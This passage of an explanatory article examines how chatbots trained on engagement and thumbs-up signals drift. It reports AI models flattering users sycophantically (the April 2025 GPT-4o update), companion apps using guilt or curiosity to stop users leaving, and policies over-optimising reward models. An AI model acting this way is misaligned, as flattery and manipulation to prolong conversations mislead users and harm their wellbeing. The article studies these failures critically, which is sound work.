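| Different base rates | The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and image requests | To recognise the type of chat |
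| Influence of earlier turns | A user who is already pleased reacts well to the next reply | To judge the user's mood |

The first bias would push a model in the opposite direction from Composer, which learned to ask too many questions.

The first two biases are probably the most dangerous, because they reward something that the model can write. The other two depend mainly on the conversation before the reply. Suppose the classifier's score is b(x) + q(x, a), where x is the situation and a is the reply. Since b is the same for every reply, it cancels out of the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, and out of any training method that compares several replies to one prompt. But a classifier that can predict thumbs from b may learn q less accurately. In a longer conversation, a model could also raise b by steering the user towards a kind of chat that gets more thumbs.

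### Version 12

Before each release, the researchers used a reward model to score the new and old versions' replies to prompts from real users and from internal testing. The win rate is how often the new version's reply scored higher, so 50% would mean no improvement. The table shows these win rates beside the results of the live tests.

| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Breadth | Depth |
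|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user prompts but the worst result with users. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed it towards replies the reward model could not score reliably, which is over-optimisation in a live product. They also blame too many emojis, although in their own results emojis appeared in 16.7% of version 12's replies, compared with 20.2% of version 10's.

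Meta then decided that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. This permits only a small change from the old version. If Meta had drawn two replies from the old version and kept the one with the higher score, that reply would have beaten a third reply from that version two-thirds of the time.

The table provides little support for the limit. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% and were among the most successful. The paper says versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, which is wrong for version 14. Under a second reward model, which compares two replies side by side, the win rate was 64.0% for version 14 and 66.8% for version 12, so a 65% limit on that model would have separated them. But only one version failed, so many other limits would fit equally well.

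The gap between the two columns of win rates is a clearer warning. It was 27 percentage points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. A reward model that rates a new version highly on one set of prompts and poorly on another has probably learned something specific to the first set.

The gains also had causes other than better training. Version 9 introduced images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with text alone, and version 10 began to send images without being asked. The paper's abstract says that seven of the eight releases improved engagement, but only six improved both measures.

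### Old data and borrowed emojis

Reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to November 2024 picked the response annotators preferred in 54.6% of comparisons from the next batch of live chats, little better than guessing. Its successor, trained on that batch, reached 66.9%. The choice of prompts also mattered. In a live test, a model trained on conversations with the latest version achieved 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than one trained on those with earlier versions. Cursor's engineers release new versions every few hours for a similar reason.

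Nie and colleagues also tested whether hiding a feature from the reward model would stop the policy from exploiting it. They removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to the earlier turns of the conversations, whose style the policy copies and then exaggerates. They now clean up these turns before training.

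Another possible explanation is that the reward model gives excited replies higher scores, and excited replies tend to contain emojis. Training would then produce more emojis even if they were removed from the replies before scoring. Repeating the experiment with emojis also removed from the earlier turns would help separate the two effects. In either case, deleting a feature from the reward model's input doesn't remove the incentive to produce it.

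### Rewards for keeping people talking

Rewarding chatbots for keeping users talking predates Meta's characters. Chai runs an app on which people talk to virtual friends and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company trained a small reward model to predict whether a user would keep talking. The simplest version counted every reply the user answered as a success and the last reply of each conversation as a failure. Counting the last two replies as failures worked slightly better.

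For each message, Chai's chatbot wrote four replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score. Chai did not retrain the chatbot itself. Choosing from four replies limits how much the chatbot's behavior can change, because no reply can become more than four times as likely as it was before.

If users answer each chatbot reply with probability c, the average conversation contains 1/(1 − c) replies. A chatbot that raises c from 0.90 to 0.92 therefore lengthens its average conversation by 25%, from 10 replies to 12.5.

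Irvine and colleagues also tried a reward that counted a reply as a success if the user did not press the button to generate a new one. They tested each reward, and a combination of the two, on separate groups of new users for 30 days. The table shows the change relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| What counted as a success | Conversation length | Regenerated replies | Users still active on day 30 |
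|---|---|---|---|
| The user continued | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user did not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward that barely lengthened conversations retained twice as many extra users as the one that lengthened them most. This difference is well outside the stated margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points. All three rewards reduced regenerated replies by about the same amount, so that reduction can't explain the difference. Perhaps people press the regenerate button when a reply breaks the story, but stop talking for many reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The paper is an unfinished draft with an "X" in place of some results, so its figures need some caution.

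Newer evidence suggests that pressing the regenerate button may not always mean the reply was bad. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, a company post about the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, reports that users press it mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love. They may already have a good reply and want a perfect one. A reward that treated each press as a failure would then penalise replies at the moments users care about most.

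### Ending a conversation or prolonging it

Two rewards can favour different replies even when the user's satisfaction is the same. Suppose a user has the answer she wanted and writes "Thanks, that's all." The assistant could reply "You're welcome, take care!" or "Before you go, shall I show you something surprising?" A reward for hearts favours the first reply, because people give hearts when they leave. A reward for continuation favours the second, because it defines the end of a conversation as a failure.

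These rewards changed the models' behavior. Meta AI said goodbye more often and asked fewer questions, while Chai's conversations grew longer. BlenderBot became more controversial when it was rewarded for getting any reply from the user. MiniMax designed its benchmark to favor continued conversation, so a response scores lower if it gives the user no "hook" for an answer.

Mixing the two rewards might cancel some of these effects, but not reliably. A weight that balances them on average would still be wrong both for users who want to leave and for users who have more to ask. The assistant would need to distinguish between these users, and neither a heart nor a further message shows which kind a user is.

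For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of responses used guilt, curiosity or other pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 57% for Talkie and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, designed for mental health, never used such pressure. The audit can't show whether engagement rewards caused this behaviour. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, despite having published a reward for continuation.

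In an experiment, 1,161 people each talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and were then free to leave or stay. When the chatbot replied with a friendly farewell, participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages. They sent an average of 3.6 when it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, and 0.93 when it said it existed only for them and needed them. Curiosity and anger helped to explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not.

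In a sample of people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. Meta's continuation classifier counts any message within ten minutes, so it would have counted "I said I'm leaving" as a success. The same tactics may drive users away later, since in a further experiment they made people more likely to say that they would stop using the app.

### Engagement and benefit

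The tests at Meta and Chai measured hearts, active days, messages and retention, but not whether people were better off. If a product is meant to entertain, people coming back to it is reasonable evidence that they enjoy it. But the results at Chai show that longer conversations do not always go with higher retention, and a study of an older chatbot found a similar pattern. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) analysed the logs of 2,000 users of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that ran from 2016 to 2019. People with very long sessions tended to have fewer of them, and those who came back frequently tended to have shorter ones. The researchers chose the sample to cover a wide range of habits, so the pattern may not hold for all users.

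Retention is also a flawed signal, because people may keep returning to something they enjoy less and less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make it warmer or colder. The warm versions joked, spoke of feelings and tried to build a relationship, while the cold ones were formal and distant.

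| Measure, 0–100 scale | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful, whole month | No significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +6 points |

People enjoyed the warm versions less over time but grew sadder at parting from them. Across all versions, 23% of participants became more attached as their liking fell. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. After four weeks, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to loneliness, social contact, anxiety, depression or general wellbeing.

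The effects were largest for moderately warm versions, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical chatbot released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to the most appealing level of warmth, which also produced the most attachment. A little more optimisation for engagement would move it closer to that level.

The trial fixed how often people talked to the chatbot, so it shows the effect of warmth, not of heavier use. The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues let the amount of use vary. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that its participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so the change could also have come from the season or the holidays. Neither trial found a benefit clear enough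 to justify treating engagement as a measure of wellbeing, but neither found severe harm in the general population.

The length of a test also affects its result. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions' lead in engagement shrank by about 0.36 points per session. The lead averaged about 10 points over the first five sessions, roughly what a seven-day test would cover, but between 7 and 8 over the whole month. MiniMax moved away from live tests of duration and number of turns partly because a week or more per test was too slow. A company would have to wait even longer to learn whether people still liked a warmer assistant after the novelty had worn off.

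## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI published two explanations, and journalists later interviewed employees who had worked on the model, so outsiders know more about this failure than about any other involving a chat assistant trained on user feedback.

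OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and it reached everyone the next day, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff monitored the model over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

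Users complained immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI writes that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

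### How the changes added up

OpenAI first trains a model like GPT-4o to imitate good answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several rewards. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

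A new reward can weaken an old one that nobody has touched. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply 0.4 lower than a plain one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.6 higher. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the advantage of flattery is

0.6w − 0.4(1 − w) = w − 0.4.

The model still learns to avoid flattery when the weight on thumbs feedback is below 40%, though less strongly than before, and it learns to flatter when the weight is above 40%.

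OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and each adjustment in this update had looked beneficial. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π₀ · exp(R/β), suggests how they could still make the model much more flattering when combined. An added reward multiplies the odds of a flattering reply, and new training data can do the same by changing π₀. Suppose 5% of replies are flattering at first and each of the three changes multiplies the odds by 4. One change alone would raise the share of flattering replies to about 17%, while all three together would raise it to about 77%.

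| Changes included | Odds of a flattering reply | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 5% |
| Any one | 0.21 | 17% |
| Any two | 0.84 | 46% |
| All three | 3.4 | 77% |

Engineers who tested the three changes one at a time would find that each raised the share of flattering replies by about 12 percentage points. Adding these increases, they would expect 42% of the combined model's replies to be flattering, but the actual figure was 77%. They would see these increases only if they counted flattering replies, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

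### The test results and the decision

The engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested those versions on a small share of users, and one that staff called HH stood out.

| Check | Result | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests (fixed sets of prompts) | Generally good, including on behaviour, but with no measure of sycophancy | Favoured release |
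| Expert testers | The model "felt" slightly off | Overruled |
| A/B test | Users liked it | Decided the matter |

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and usage patterns. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to HH daily.

The accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to the Times, members of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going, and they opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, managers gave favourable numbers more weight than the experts' impressions. The programmer Simon Willison, in his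 commentary on OpenAI's explanation (2025), considers this the biggest mistake.

The numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs ratings to help evaluate it, and because flattery had raised ratings in the experiments described earlier. But the expert testers could notice a problem that nobody had written a test for, and their judgment didn't depend on whether users enjoyed the replies.

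It is less obvious why people in the A/B test liked a model that the public ridiculed. They may have liked it because each of them saw only their own conversations. A user who is told that her idea is brilliant may believe it until she sees the model telling everyone else the same thing. Or perhaps the people who complained in public were unusual, and most users went on enjoying the praise. The ratings from that weekend might settle the question, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

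### How much the thumbs contributed

OpenAI says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift towards flattery. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory did so generally. The Times is more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

To test whether the thumbs reward increased flattery, researchers would usually run an ablation, training the same update without that reward and comparing how often the two models flatter people. Testing every combination of the three changes would take eight models. OpenAI has published no such comparison.

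The timing suggests that the thumbs reward introduced in April was not the only cause, because GG, a version from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI replaced HH with GG, which had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company wanted to keep.

OpenAI may have used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training before April, though. Its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes them as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models. Willison was surprised that the second explanation seemed to present their use as new, since OpenAI had collected the ratings for years. Both explanations could be right if the April update used the ratings in a new way.

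Another possible cause is training on users' choices between answers. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks the user to choose, and it did so millions of times a day. Schechner and colleagues reported in *The Wall Street Journal* (reproduced in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*) that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on these choices, which staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily on such signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. Engineers continued to rely on the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. This would help explain why GG was already sycophantic, but the evidence comes from unnamed employees, and again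 there is no ablation.

Both signals are deliberate judgements rather than clicks, and Meta found that thumbs-up also tend to cluster at the end of chats. The case therefore shows that people can say they approve of a model that has changed for the worse, but it doesn't show what a reward for copying or clicking would have done. The daily return rate is implicit feedback, but according to the Times, OpenAI used it to choose between finished versions, not as a training reward. GitHub used developers' reactions in the same way.

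The case is also poor evidence about the most serious harms. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, but the crises occurred over a much longer period. They raise questions about GPT-4o as a whole, and experts disagree about how far the chatbot caused them.

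### New rules for releases

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those involving personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even subtle updates. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to the Times.

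In its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would help only if the company measured satisfaction by something other than return visits. HH had already done well on daily return, so rewarding return visits would have favoured it. Asking users weeks later whether ChatGPT's advice had been good might have favoured another version.

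In August 2025, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said it watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The first aim is close to the latent preference, but the post doesn't explain how OpenAI measures it. Return visits are easier to measure but have the weaknesses described earlier.

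In the same post, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Its safety researchers had suggested them after the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, which the company ran with MIT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea then lapsed for months, partly because some employees thought the study was too small. The reminder has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Someone who clicks the second may just want to stop, so this click would also make a poor reward.

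### User signals after the rollback

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less agreeable by design. Many users found it cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

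In a December memo quoted by the *Wall Street Journal*, Altman made improving ChatGPT the first priority and asked for "better use of user signals", citing the top spot on LM Arena as an example of what to aim for. One person who had worked on GPT-4o told the *Journal* that training on such signals had given daily use a "wow" bump. OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had adjusted its training to keep such feedback from having too much influence. It didn't disclose how much weight it gives user feedback, so outsiders can't check how much influence the feedback still has.

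When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, but Fortune (2026) estimates that this could mean about 100,000 people. Many of them protested. Their loyalty, like a return rate, could reflect either benefit or dependence.

In January 2026, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the advertisements the following month. According to *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*, she pointed to reports that the company already optimised for daily active users, and she thought it probably did so by making the model more flattering.

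The promise and the reports can both be true. Someone who asks ChatGPT one quick question every day is active seven days a week but spends only a few minutes on it, while someone who works with it for three hours every Sunday is active one day a week. A company that optimises for daily users would try to get the second person to use ChatGPT like the first, even if that person then spent less total time on it.

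Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, is more critical of return visits as a measure. It lists them, along with time spent, among the measures that "aren't necessarily aligned with being genuinely helpful", and notes that the most useful conversation may be a short one. But the post explains why Claude carries no advertisements, and doesn't describe what part user feedback plays in Claude's training. The 2026 accounts by Meta and Cursor, described earlier, are much more specific about the signals those companies train on.
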